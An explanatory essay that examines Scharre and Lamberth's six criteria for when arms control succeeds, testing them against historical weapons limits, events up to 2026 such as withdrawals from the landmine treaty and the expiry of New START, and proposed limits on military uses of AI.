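# Scharre and Lamberth's criteria for when AI arms control can succeed

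## What are the criteria, and where do they come from?

Arms control means agreements or tacit understandings by which states limit the development, production, fielding or use of weapons. States have tried it with poison gas, submarines, bombers, landmines and nuclear missiles. Some attempts have held, such as the 1995 ban on lasers meant to blind people permanently, while others, such as the limits on bombing cities, broke down in war. Activists now want bans on some weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI). Sceptics answer that AI is a general-purpose technology, developed mostly by civilian companies, and too widespread to control.

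In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth used the historical record to examine why states had restrained themselves with some weapons and not with others, and reduced the answer to six criteria. They concluded that a ban on all military AI is probably unachievable, but that limits on particular uses may be possible. Both worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Scharre, a former Army Ranger, had earlier led the Pentagon working group that drafted US policy on autonomy in weapons.

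CNAS published the report on October 12, 2022, and the same text is on arXiv as a preprint. In spring 2023 the *Texas National Security Review* ran a shorter adaptation, Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. The criteria are the same in both, but the article omits the report's long appendix of historical cases, has much more on controlling computer chips, and differs in wording enough to matter in a couple of places.

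### What counts as arms control, and as success

Scharre and Lamberth sort arms control by the stage of a weapon's life it applies to. Nonproliferation agreements, such as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, come earliest and aim to keep the underlying technology from spreading. Bans, such as those on landmines and cluster munitions, allow access to the technology but forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapon. Limits on quantity, such as the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, let states have a weapon but cap the number. Rules on use apply in war and forbid either all use of a weapon or certain ways of using it. Any of these can rest on a treaty, customary law, a non-binding arrangement or no explicit agreement, as when the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying neutron bombs.

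Scharre and Lamberth judge arms control by how states behave, so legal form matters little to them. Arms control succeeds when states restrain what they develop, how much of it they build, how they deploy it or how they use it, and a treaty that changes none of this is a failure. Success is usually a matter of degree. They count the Chemical Weapons Convention, which some states have violated, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which held for a time and then collapsed, as partial successes because even imperfect restraint can spare civilians and soldiers or make a crisis less dangerous.

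This test is sensible but lenient, because a limit can pass it even if states had little wish to use the weapon anyway. Low military value is also Scharre and Lamberth's main explanation for why limits succeed.

Scharre and Lamberth assume that arms control usually fails. Rivals need trust to agree on limits, and they trust each other less as their rivalry intensifies. Inspections could build some trust, but they may also show a rival where to strike.

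### Watts's six factors and Crootof's eight

Two legal scholars had already worked through much of the same history. Sean Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, looked for properties of weapons that predict whether states will accept legal limits on them. He found six:

- Effectiveness, which Watts thinks may matter most. An effective weapon reaches enemies whom other weapons cannot reach, or it wins wars. Incendiaries reach soldiers inside fortifications, and states have kept them lawful against combatants despite long campaigns over the suffering they cause.
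- Novelty, where the record is mixed. States agreed to early limits on gas and on bombardment from balloons, but resisted early limits on submarines and nuclear weapons.
- Deployment. States accept limits more readily before their forces have come to rely on a weapon. No state had fielded blinding lasers when the ban came. Widely fielded weapons resist prohibition, though landmines show that patient campaigning can wear the resistance down.
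- Medical compatibility. Weapons whose wounds a field hospital can treat tend to escape regulation. Weapons that defeat treatment, such as fragments that X-rays cannot detect, attract it.
- Disruptiveness. Dominant powers try to outlaw weapons that threaten their position, and nearly always fail. The medieval Church's ban on the crossbow came to nothing, and so did repeated efforts to ban submarines.
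- Notoriety. Public disgust makes regulation likelier, whether it arises by itself or through a campaign.

Watts heavily qualifies the list. Politics, religion, timing and personalities may matter more than any feature of the weapon itself, and a ban on a weapon may fail even where rules on how armies use it could work.

Rebecca Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, asked the narrower question of what successful bans have in common. She named eight traits: the weapon causes superfluous injury, is inherently indiscriminate, or is ineffective; other means can achieve the same military end; the ban is clear and narrow; earlier law already covers the weapon or related ones; public campaigns press for the ban; and enough states commit to it, including those that make or use the weapon. In her reading, most failed bans targeted weapons that were both extremely effective and unique in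 what they could do. She says that the list is not exhaustive and that she has not weighed the traits against each other.

Crootof doubts that calling a weapon unlawful because it causes unnecessary suffering does much for a ban's chances, and she observes that campaigners make this argument about nearly every weapon. The injuries can help a ban indirectly, if they rouse the public. Her view is more sceptical than the summary in the CNAS report, where Scharre and Lamberth present her as finding that weapons which cause unnecessary suffering are more likely to be banned.

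In November 2015 Crootof merged the two lists in an essay for Lawfare, a website on national security law (she counted seven factors in Watts, not six). Both scholars were writing about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input, and both were pessimistic about restricting them. Crootof found that only one of her eight traits, the strength of the civil society campaign, clearly favoured a ban. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, thought states were unlikely to agree to specific rules soon.

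### From the earlier lists to six criteria

Scharre had been working on the subject for years before the CNAS report. In *Army of None* (2018), he wrote for a general audience about autonomous weapons and the movement to ban them. His doctoral thesis at King's College London, *Autonomous weapons and stability*, followed in March 2020. Scharre and Lamberth cite it repeatedly in the notes to the CNAS report, including for the claim that complicated rules survive better in peacetime than in war. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers could make claims about their systems that others can check, came out a month after the thesis. Its appendix on arms control has a version of the criteria with four conditions, the first of which is clear lines, and its references include Crootof, Watts and *Army of None*. Scharre and Lamberth also acknowledge Crootof's comments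 on the draft of the CNAS report.

Scharre and Lamberth call their scheme a slightly revised approach that builds on Watts and Crootof. The three schemes correspond roughly as follows.

| Scharre and Lamberth | Watts | Crootof |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Effectiveness | Ineffectiveness; other means to the same end |
| Perceived horribleness | Medical compatibility; disruptiveness, with the opposite effect | Superfluous injury; indiscriminate effects |
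| Clarity | – | Clear and narrow prohibition |
| Ability to comply | – | – |
| Verifiability | – | Treated as a benefit of clarity |
| Number of states needed | – | State commitment |
| Path dependence | – | Prior regulation |
| Time | Novelty; deployment | – |
| Reciprocity | – | – |

Watts had concentrated on the weapon, and Crootof on the weapon and the wording of the ban. Scharre and Lamberth's main additions concern what happens after states sign: whether armies can comply, whether rivals can tell if they do, and what a violation would provoke.

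The six criteria do not list public campaigning as a separate factor, as both earlier lists do. Under the six criteria, campaigning can work only by influencing how horrible a weapon seems.

### Desirability: military value and perceived horribleness

Desirability is how much states want a limit on a weapon. It depends on the weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness. Scharre and Lamberth also describe it as the balance between a state's wish to have the weapon itself and its wish to deny it to its enemies.

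Military value depends on how effective a weapon is and whether it does something no other weapon can. The second part explains some bans that effectiveness alone would not. A laser that permanently blinds soldiers is useful for disabling them, but one that dazzles them for a few moments does nearly the same job. States gave up very little by banning blinding lasers in 1995 because the ban still allows dazzling lasers.

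Perceived horribleness is the harm states see in a weapon, and it includes more than cruelty. A bullet that leaves glass in the body counts because surgeons cannot find the glass by X-ray and the extra suffering brings no military advantage. Weapons also count if they kill civilians indiscriminately, make a crisis unstable, or start an expensive arms race. Avoiding the cost of competing in warships was a main motive for the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. Weapons that threaten the political or social order, as the crossbow and early firearms did, count as well.

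Horribleness here is a matter of perception. Scharre and Lamberth admit that it is not obvious why blinding a soldier is worse than killing one, or why death by poison is worse than other deaths in war. Police may use tear gas on rioters, but the Chemical Weapons Convention bars armies from using it on enemy soldiers. Perceptions can result from a ban as well as lead to one. Crootof notes that the treaty against anti-personnel landmines gets much of the credit for the stigma they now carry, and that military manuals have come to describe biological weapons as forbidden because they are indiscriminate, although a treaty forbids them anyway. Anyone who uses perceived horribleness to predict a ban therefore has to measure it before the ban exists.

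Scharre and Lamberth list disruption as a reason for states to want control, whereas Watts treats it as a strong sign that control will fail. Both can be right, because a weapon that could topple the leading powers gives them a motive to outlaw it and everyone else a motive to acquire it. "Desirability" combines these motives, and the criteria do not specify whose should count.

### Feasibility: clarity, ability to comply, verifiability and number of states

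Feasibility is whether a limit that states want can be made to hold.

Clarity means that everyone can tell what a rule permits and what it forbids. Scharre and Lamberth strongly emphasise simplicity and favour rules with an obvious focal point, such as "no gas", over rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and not in others. A rule can be this simple and still follow Crootof's advice to keep bans narrow. The blinding-laser ban, for example, covers a small class of weapons and forbids that class completely. The landmine and cluster-munition treaties achieve a similar effect by making "never under any circumstances" the headline rule and putting the exceptions in the definitions.

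Ability to comply means whether armed forces can follow a rule in practice during war. They may fail because the rule is too demanding. Before the First World War, the law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant crew aboard before sinking their ship, which left the submarine vulnerable to even a lightly armed merchant ship. Forces may also break a rule by accident. Lamberth and Scharre give this more prominence than the 2022 report did. They point out that governments control their forces imperfectly, and that a rule is hard to maintain if a lost bomber crew can break it by mistake.

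Short summaries of the scheme often omit the ability to comply. Lamberth and Scharre omit it themselves when introducing their article, saying that states could prohibit some AI applications if they had clarity about the ban and a way to verify it. The omission matters because every state might understand a rule and want to keep it but still break it, which inspectors can't prevent.

Verifiability is whether states can find out, by inspection or their own observation, if others are complying. Scharre and Lamberth accept any method that provides enough transparency. Weapons that a state can develop in secret, such as chemical and nuclear ones, may need formal inspections. The superpowers relied on their own satellites to verify the missile treaties of the 1970s.

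The last criterion is the number of states that must agree for a limit to work. This number can be low because power is concentrated, as in the Cold War, when a treaty mostly required agreement between Washington and Moscow. It can also be low because few states can build the weapon, as with long-range ballistic missiles. The more widely a weapon spreads, the more states have to agree. Which states join also matters. Like Crootof, Scharre and Lamberth do not count a ban as a success if most of the world ratifies it but the states that make or use the weapon stay out.

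### Reciprocity, path dependence and time

Three further influences run through the whole scheme without being criteria themselves.

Reciprocity means that each side keeps to a limit because it expects the other to answer a breach in kind. Scharre and Lamberth hold that armies at war fear enemy reprisal far more than the world's disapproval. They introduce reciprocity under desirability, as a reason for states to go on wanting a limit, but it is also why verifiability matters, since a state cannot answer a breach it has not noticed. Reciprocity does not protect victims who cannot hit back, such as the Syrians whom Bashar al-Assad gassed.

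Path dependence means new limits tend to build on earlier ones. Ancient prohibitions on poison probably helped the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons, and the 1997 landmine treaty probably made the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions easier to achieve.

Scharre and Lamberth write that time "undergirds all the rest", because every other judgement can change. Aircraft became more valuable as they improved, and the early rules on bombing did not survive. Chemical weapons, by contrast, became more stigmatised. With a new technology, states have to guess how valuable and how horrific it will be, and exactly how it will be used. Scharre and Lamberth think a rule about a weapon's purpose is more likely to last if those guesses are wrong than a rule about its technical features.

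### How the parts combine

Scharre and Lamberth say that military value is the most important factor in desirability, and that arms control is most likely to succeed when desirability and feasibility are both high. They don't weight or score the criteria, or set a threshold above which a limit should hold.

Scharre and Lamberth also leave open whether the feasibility criteria are requirements or merely advantages. Some of their wording suggests requirements, as when they write that clear lines "must exist" and that being able to observe a competitor's compliance is "the essential element". But their treatment of cases suggests that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. They explain that the treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, succeeded despite very complicated rules because only two parties had to agree and the rules governed peacetime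 arsenals, not conduct in battle. A proposal that is strong on three criteria and weak on the fourth fails if the criteria are requirements, but may still work if they can compensate for one another.

Scharre and Lamberth add that arms control can fail even when all the signs are favourable, because a state may decide that a potentially war-winning weapon is worth more than the agreement.

### Nuclear and chemical weapons compared

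Scharre and Lamberth illustrate desirability by contrasting nuclear and chemical weapons. States have mostly kept chemical weapons out of war, while nuclear disarmament remains far off, even though nuclear weapons are more horrible because they cause more suffering, kill more civilians and do lasting damage to the environment. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this difference to military value, since nuclear weapons give their owners a decisive battlefield advantage. In the later article, Lamberth and Scharre instead call them "uniquely politically effective", a description that better fits weapons no state has used in war since 1945.

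Military value is only part of what decides whether states use a weapon. Poison gas is useful because even the threat of it forces soldiers into masks and protective suits, in which they see less, breathe with difficulty and shoot badly. Scharre and Lamberth argue that many more armies would use it if military value alone decided. Most states refrain because of the added suffering it causes and the fear that enemies would use it against them in return.

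The strength of this second step depends on how useful gas is as a weapon, and the earlier scholars disagree about that. Watts thinks chemical weapons never offered enough advantage to count as effective, in which case states gave up little by banning them and there was little military value for horribleness to outweigh. Crootof holds that chemical weapons have proved useful in many situations and that the ban on them is nonetheless among the most effective in existence. The chemical ban is good evidence that horribleness can outweigh real military value only if Crootof is right.

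The comparison also judges the two weapons by different standards. Scharre and Lamberth fault nuclear arms control for not achieving abolition but credit chemical arms control with preventing most use. Their own test is restrained behaviour, and by that test nuclear arms control has done rather well. The CNAS report lists the limits on nuclear proliferation among the most successful agreements, alongside the chemical and biological bans. The contrast therefore supports only a narrower claim, that high military value is an obstacle to giving a weapon up altogether. It provides little evidence about caps, nonproliferation or rules on use, and none about feasibility, where the small number of nuclear powers ought to have made agreement easier.

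*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper that compares AI governance with past arms control on eight dimensions, draws the same contrast but also considers economic value, which Scharre and Lamberth's definition of military value leaves out. Nuclear weapons are valuable only to armed forces, and the economic incentive to develop them is weak. AI is valuable to both armies and economies, so a state that accepted broad limits on it could be giving up growth as well as military power.

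## Does the history of weapons bans support the criteria?

Scharre and Lamberth draw their main historical comparison from the two world wars. The great powers used poison gas heavily in the First World War but hardly at all on the battlefields of the Second. In 1939 Britain and Germany tried to spare each other's cities from bombing, but gave up within about a year. Any theory of arms control should explain why the same governments, fighting the same war, kept one limit and abandoned the other.

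### Gas in the two world wars

A declaration agreed at The Hague in 1899 banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. On April 22, 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let 170 tons of chlorine drift towards the French and British lines. The gas killed or injured some 6,000 French troops. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles, though it had already fired gas shells twice, to no effect. British troops released chlorine at Loos a few months later, and soon both sides were firing gas shells without any legal excuse. Gas killed few soldiers who had protective gear, so it caused only about 90,000 deaths, less than 1 percent of the war's total.

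The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned all use of gas in war, though many states ratified it on the condition that they could retaliate with gas. All the major powers held chemical weapons when the Second World War began. Britain planned to use them if Germany invaded, and the United States considered using them in an invasion of Japan. Japan used small amounts of gas against China, which had no chemical weapons, and Germany murdered people with gas in the Holocaust. Neither country made significant use of gas in battle against an enemy that could retaliate with it.

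Scharre and Lamberth think the main difference between the two world wars was what governments knew about gas. In 1915 it was untried and might have broken the stalemate. By 1939 governments knew that it would not decide a campaign and that the enemy would retaliate. The comparison therefore supports both military value and reciprocity as criteria. But the rule had also become clearer. The 1899 declaration did not cover gas released from canisters and the 1925 Protocol did, so clarity may explain part of the difference.

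### Why restraint on bombing collapsed

When war broke out in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the European powers not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the existing law protected only "undefended" cities and that Warsaw had defences. Poland could barely retaliate. Hitler was more careful with Britain, and kept any decision to bomb civilians in reprisal for himself. After Germany bombed Rotterdam, Britain extended its raids to industrial targets in German cities, but both governments still told their air forces to aim at military objectives.

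On the night of August 24, 1940, several German bombers lost their way and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return. Hitler launched the Blitz, and both sides went on to bomb each other's cities deliberately.

The economist Thomas Schelling offered an explanation for the difference. Enemies who cannot negotiate have to guess where the other side will stop, and they are most likely to settle on a line that is simple, conspicuous and not a matter of degree. "No gas" is such a line, while "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. Limits on bombing were always a matter of degree. The permitted targets grew from ships to military sites on land, then to factories inside cities, and at each step the side that escalated could tell itself that it was only retaliating.

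Scharre and Lamberth add that gas was easier to control. Commanders could keep it in central depots, whereas bombing depended heavily on crews flying over blacked-out cities at night. The comparison is therefore good evidence that feasibility matters, but it can't show which part of feasibility mattered most, because the ban on gas was clearer, easier to obey and easier to observe than the limits on bombing.

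Military value may explain more of the difference between gas and city bombing than Scharre and Lamberth allow. They rule it out because bombing cities was largely ineffective, but that judgment relies on hindsight. Before the war, the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet predicted that bombed populations would rise up and demand peace. Hugh Trenchard, head of the Royal Air Force, claimed that bombing did 20 times as much damage to morale as to material. Given what airmen believed in 1939, strategic bombing seemed far more valuable than gas, so desirability alone might explain why restraint failed. Scharre and Lamberth respond that they find no evidence that political leaders in Britain or Germany expected bombing to bring quick surrender. In their account, both governments wanted restraint and lost it through accident and anger. The events of August 1940 support their account of how restraint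 ended, but don't show whether it would have survived the war without the accident.

### Submarines and the ability to comply

The rule that a submarine must warn a merchant ship and rescue its crew was clear, but submarines could hardly obey it. Surfacing was dangerous, and they had no room for another ship's crew.

Germany mostly tried to follow the rule at first. Its submarines began the First World War by attacking mainly warships, and the few times they stopped merchant ships, they fired a warning shot and saw to the crew's safety. But Britain had armed its merchant ships. It told Parliament that the guns were purely defensive, but told captains to fire on any submarine that was obviously pursuing them. Germany moved back and forth between attack and restraint until January 1917, when it declared unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to break the stalemate. States reaffirmed the rule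 in 1930 and 1936 anyway. Germany ordered its navy to follow it on the day Britain declared war in 1939, but relaxed the order within weeks. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor.

The rule restricting submarine attacks on merchant ships is the best case for treating the ability to comply as a separate criterion. It also shows that an enemy can take that ability away. Arming merchant ships, and later equipping them to radio a submarine's position, made the rule much more dangerous to obey.

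Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on submarines might have worked where the rules on their use did not. But other states rejected a ban twice, when Russia proposed one in 1899 and when Britain proposed one at the Washington conference of 1921–22. These refusals point to a weakness in the argument for simple bans. States accept a total ban most readily when they don't much want the weapon, and insist on complicated exceptions when they do. If total bans have a better record, the weapons' low military value could explain both the simple wording and the success.

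### Where complicated rules held, and where purpose mattered

The treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are the main exception to the preference for simplicity. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and other treaties set detailed limits on launchers and missile defences. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this exception to the small number of parties and the peacetime setting.

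Later events support the point about the number of states. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it feared missiles from North Korea and Iran. Russia complained that the INF Treaty did not bind China and tested missiles that the treaty prohibited, and the United States withdrew in 2019. In both cases, more states had come to matter while the rules stayed the same. But relations between Washington and Moscow had also soured, so the number of states can't be the only cause.

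Scharre and Lamberth's example of a rule about purpose is the ban on blinding lasers, which covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and sets no limit on their power. The St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868, by contrast, used a weight limit, outlawing exploding or inflammable projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Armies now routinely violate this weight limit with tracer rounds and small explosive projectiles, but they still respect the declaration's purpose by avoiding bullets meant to explode inside a person.

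Two cases are weak support for a general rule about drafting. States gave up little when they banned blinding lasers, so no government that badly wanted the weapon has yet tested the wording. The 1899 ban on bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body has also largely held on the battlefield, even though it defines the bullets by how they behave and not by intent.

### What Morrow found in 48 wars

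It is easy to pick individual cases that fit the criteria. Lamberth and Scharre cite a more systematic study by the political scientist James Morrow, which covers 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991. According to New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War*, Morrow split each war into pairs of opponents, such as the United States and Japan, and coded how far each side complied with the law in nine areas, including the treatment of prisoners and civilians. Violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare," though democracies were somewhat more likely to keep complying after an enemy's breach.

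Morrow's book *Order within Anarchy* also has evidence on the ability to comply. He found that compliance varied with how much opportunity individual soldiers had to commit violations, which fits the contrast between gas stored in a depot and bombers flying over a city.

Scharre and Lamberth write that an agreement's legal status has "little to no bearing" on its success. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) provides some evidence against this. It found that reciprocity was stronger when both opponents had ratified the relevant treaty, and that democracies that had ratified were more likely to comply. Ratification made no difference to the behaviour of non-democracies. However, *Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco 2011) examined interstate wars from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that states which had signed the Hague or Geneva conventions killed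 fewer civilians. I think treaties probably help enemies who can punish each other's breaches, and do much less for civilians, who cannot punish anyone.

### Counting the 44 cases

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 historical attempts at arms control in a table taken from Scharre's doctoral thesis. The rows are grouped below by type of rule and by outcome.

| Type of rule | Held, fully or mostly | Mixed or some success | Held, then collapsed or came under threat | Failed or short-lived | Unknown | Total |
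|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| Regulated use | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Ban on making or possessing | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Ban, limit or norm on deployment | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Limit on quantity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Nonproliferation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Other | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 44 |

Of the 41 attempts with a known outcome, 25 held at least mostly. The table leaves out all the weapons that nobody tried to limit, which helps explain why the record looks good even though Scharre and Lamberth call successful arms control the exception. Some rows also overlap, since gas and chemical weapons appear in several and the Outer Space Treaty accounts for two. Another row combines five nuclear agreements, from SALT I to New START.

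A bigger problem is that the table has columns for outcome, legal status and motive, but none for the six criteria. It shows that arms control has often worked, but readers can't use it to test whether the criteria explain why. For example, they can't check whether verifiable agreements lasted longer than unverifiable ones, or whether clarity still helps once military value is held constant.

The counts seem to favour total bans, since no attempt to regulate use clearly succeeded. But there were only three such attempts, and the classification is questionable because the four failed bans on use were all partial or temporary. The Church forbade the crossbow only against Christians, the 1899 gas declaration covered only projectiles, the 1907 rule on bombing protected only undefended cities, and the first ban on dropping projectiles from balloons lasted just five years. Counting these four as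 regulations instead would leave total bans with no failures among cases with known outcomes.

But several of the successful bans were also partial. The laser ban allows dazzling, the ban on environmental warfare covers only "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects, and many states that joined the 1925 Protocol reserved the right to retaliate. Almost any ban can be called total or partial, depending on how broadly one defines the weapon. Unless someone fixes the definition in advance, it is tempting to call the bans that worked total and the ones that failed partial.

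The same mistake is easy to make with military value. To show that horror can outweigh usefulness, Scharre and Lamberth stress that gas hampers an enemy by forcing soldiers into masks. To explain restraint in the Second World War, they say that gas would have made the war more horrible "without adding any significant military advantage." Each statement may be true of a different situation, but a theory is hard to prove wrong if its users can rate a weapon's value higher or lower to suit the outcome.

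Scharre and Lamberth could reply that some of their evidence predates the outcome. British planners, for instance, expected explosives to work better than gas against troops landing on the beaches before anyone knew that both sides would refrain from using gas. They could also say they claim only to have found factors that "seem to influence" success. I think the best defence is to see how the criteria have fared since publication.

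### What has happened since 2022

In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth rated the landmine treaty "generally successful," which is generous given that the United States, Russia and China had never joined. But they also wrote that mines have clear military value, and that states watching the war in Ukraine might wonder whether the goodwill they had earned by giving up mines was worth it.

Five states gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty: Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia in June, Finland in July and Poland in August, according to Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Poland's exit was the last to take effect, on February 20, 2026, and left the treaty with 162 members, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again, according to Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban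 Treaty*. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty while it is at war, which Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) calls unlawful.

The criteria explain this rather well. The treaty was as clear as ever and mines were no less cruel. Global Rift reports that mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, at least 84 percent of them civilians. But mines had become more valuable to states that feared a Russian invasion, and Russia, a non-member that uses mines heavily, showed no restraint for those states to reciprocate. All five states border Russia, but so does Norway, which has stayed in the treaty, so military value isn't the only factor.

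Cluster munitions are weaker evidence for the table. Scharre and Lamberth also rated that treaty "generally successful", though they wrote in their text that it had done less well than the landmine ban. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave it. Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, reports new threats of procurement and proliferation.

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Washington wanted a future agreement to cover China's growing arsenal and the Russian weapons that New START left out, but China refused to join talks at that stage. Scharre and Lamberth had warned that China's build-up could complicate further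 reductions, so this supports their criterion on the number of states needed for an agreement. Still, that number is partly a political choice. President Trump said in January 2026 that he would make a deal with Russia without China.

The limits lasted longer than some of the means of enforcing them. After Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, both governments said they would voluntarily keep to its central limits, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration*. Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, according to an assessment quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. In February 2026 Russia's foreign minister said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, Liang reports. This reciprocity without a treaty is much what one would expect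 from the criteria, but nobody knows how long it can last without inspections.

The reports of chemical weapons in Ukraine are harder to interpret. In May 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and of using riot control agents to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of fortified positions. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of similar attacks. In November 2024 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the chemical weapons ban, confirmed that samples from the Ukrainian front contained the tear gas CS, but did not say who had used it. If the accusations against Russia are right, military value and weak reciprocity both help explain the attacks, because gas is useful against entrenched troops and Ukraine has no declared chemical arsenal to retaliate with. The rule against gas is also least clear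 for tear gas, which police may use but armies may not. Chloropicrin's status is not ambiguous in this way, so an unclear rule can explain only part of the problem.

A simpler explanation for why these limits failed is that Russia invaded Ukraine and relations between the great powers collapsed. Hostility between states is not one of the six criteria, though it affects nearly all of them. But hostility alone would not predict which limits fail, or where. The criteria help explain why the landmine treaty lost members along Russia's border but kept nearly all the others.

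## Which military uses of AI meet the criteria, and what have states agreed?

Lamberth and Scharre compare AI, which has many civilian uses, to electricity and the internal combustion engine. They write that banning all military AI would be like nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization."

A ban on all military AI would do badly on at least three of the six criteria. It would be unclear, because people disagree about what counts as AI, whereas everyone knew what "no gas" meant. Many states would have to take part, because AI is so widespread. Armies would also have to give up a great deal, since the ban would cover supply planning and aircraft maintenance as well as weapons.

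The industrial age is also somewhat encouraging, because states agreed to limit exploding bullets, poison gas and submarines without giving up chemistry or engines. Lamberth and Scharre point out that when those limits failed, it was because the way the weapons worked in practice made the rules hard to keep, not because the weapons were hard to define.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, though, because an autonomous drone may differ from a piloted one only in its software, while a submarine is easy to tell from a surface ship. A ban on one narrow use of AI can therefore still be hard to define.

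### The trouble with regulating early

AI is also new, which both helps and hinders arms control. It helps because armies don't yet rely on it. Lamberth and Scharre list several successful early bans, including those on blinding lasers and on nuclear weapons in space or on the seabed.

Arms control is harder when states have to guess what they are regulating. For example, states banned expanding bullets from war in 1899, but police forces now widely use them, partly because they are less likely to pass through one person and hit another.

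Hype makes these guesses less accurate. Many armed forces regard AI as "game-changing", though Lamberth and Scharre suspect that the talk often exceeds the investment. Exaggerated hopes raise the perceived military value of AI weapons, and a belief in superhuman precision can make the weapons seem less dangerous and therefore less horrible. Lamberth and Scharre expect opinions to become more realistic as armies field real systems, but by then armies may depend on the weapons, which would make states less willing to give them up.

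### Three narrower proposals

The criteria are more useful for judging specific limits. Three proposals show how differently AI applications can score:

- A ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended this since 2021, and Scharre discussed it in *Army of None* as an alternative to banning all autonomous weapons.
- A commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear launch.
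- An "international autonomous incidents agreement", which Lamberth and Scharre propose for uncrewed vessels. Their model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union.

Asterisks in the table mark Lamberth and Scharre's own judgements. The other entries apply their criteria to questions they left open.

| Criterion | Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Human control over nuclear launch | Incidents agreement for autonomous vessels |
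|---|---|---|---|
| Military value of what states give up | Moderate, and rising with jamming | Low for most nuclear powers | Low |
| Perceived horribleness | Moderate; strong feelings, but no distinctive injury | Very high | Low; the fear is of accidental escalation |
| Clarity | Good as a slogan, poor in hard cases | Good for the launch order, poor for the advice behind it | Good |
| Ability to comply | Fair; mistakes are likely | Good | Fair; depends on reliable software |
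| Verifiability | Poor* | Poor* | Good, though a software update could change behaviour* |
| Number of states needed | Many* | Few | Two to begin with |

### Autonomous weapons that target people

Autonomy is most valuable where humans react too slowly, as when a ship must shoot down a salvo of missiles. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still allow such defences. Against infantry, a remotely piloted drone can do nearly the same job as an autonomous one, much as dazzling lasers can replace blinding ones.

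But a piloted drone is a good substitute only while its radio link works. Heavy jamming in Ukraine has encouraged both sides to fit drones with software that can complete an attack after the pilot loses contact. Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable also resist jamming, though the cable limits where they can fly. The military value of an autonomous weapon therefore depends partly on how well the alternatives work, which changes from month to month.

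Many people find it abhorrent for a machine to decide to kill someone. The victim's wounds are the same as those from a piloted drone, so the horror comes from how the attacker made the decision. The victim usually can't see whether a machine decided, and the enemy can't easily prove it.

It is unclear how the rule "No machine may choose to kill a person" would apply in many cases, though it sounds like a good focal point. A tank, for example, is an object with people inside. A pilot may pick out a soldier and let software track them, or approve an attack on everyone in a trench. A ban that dealt with all these cases would need the kind of exceptions that have weakened other rules in wartime. Armies could also break the ban by accident if a weapon designed to attack vehicles mistook a group of people for a vehicle.

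The criteria therefore predict that states with advanced weapons programmes will resist a ban, and so far they have. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also contains the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a legally binding deal in 2026. Before the convention's review conference that November, Brazil and six other countries proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

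Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, supporters began with a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, they gave up the word "protocol" and settled for an "instrument" of uncertain legal status. At about two in the morning on the last day, the draft still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 both phrases had been removed.

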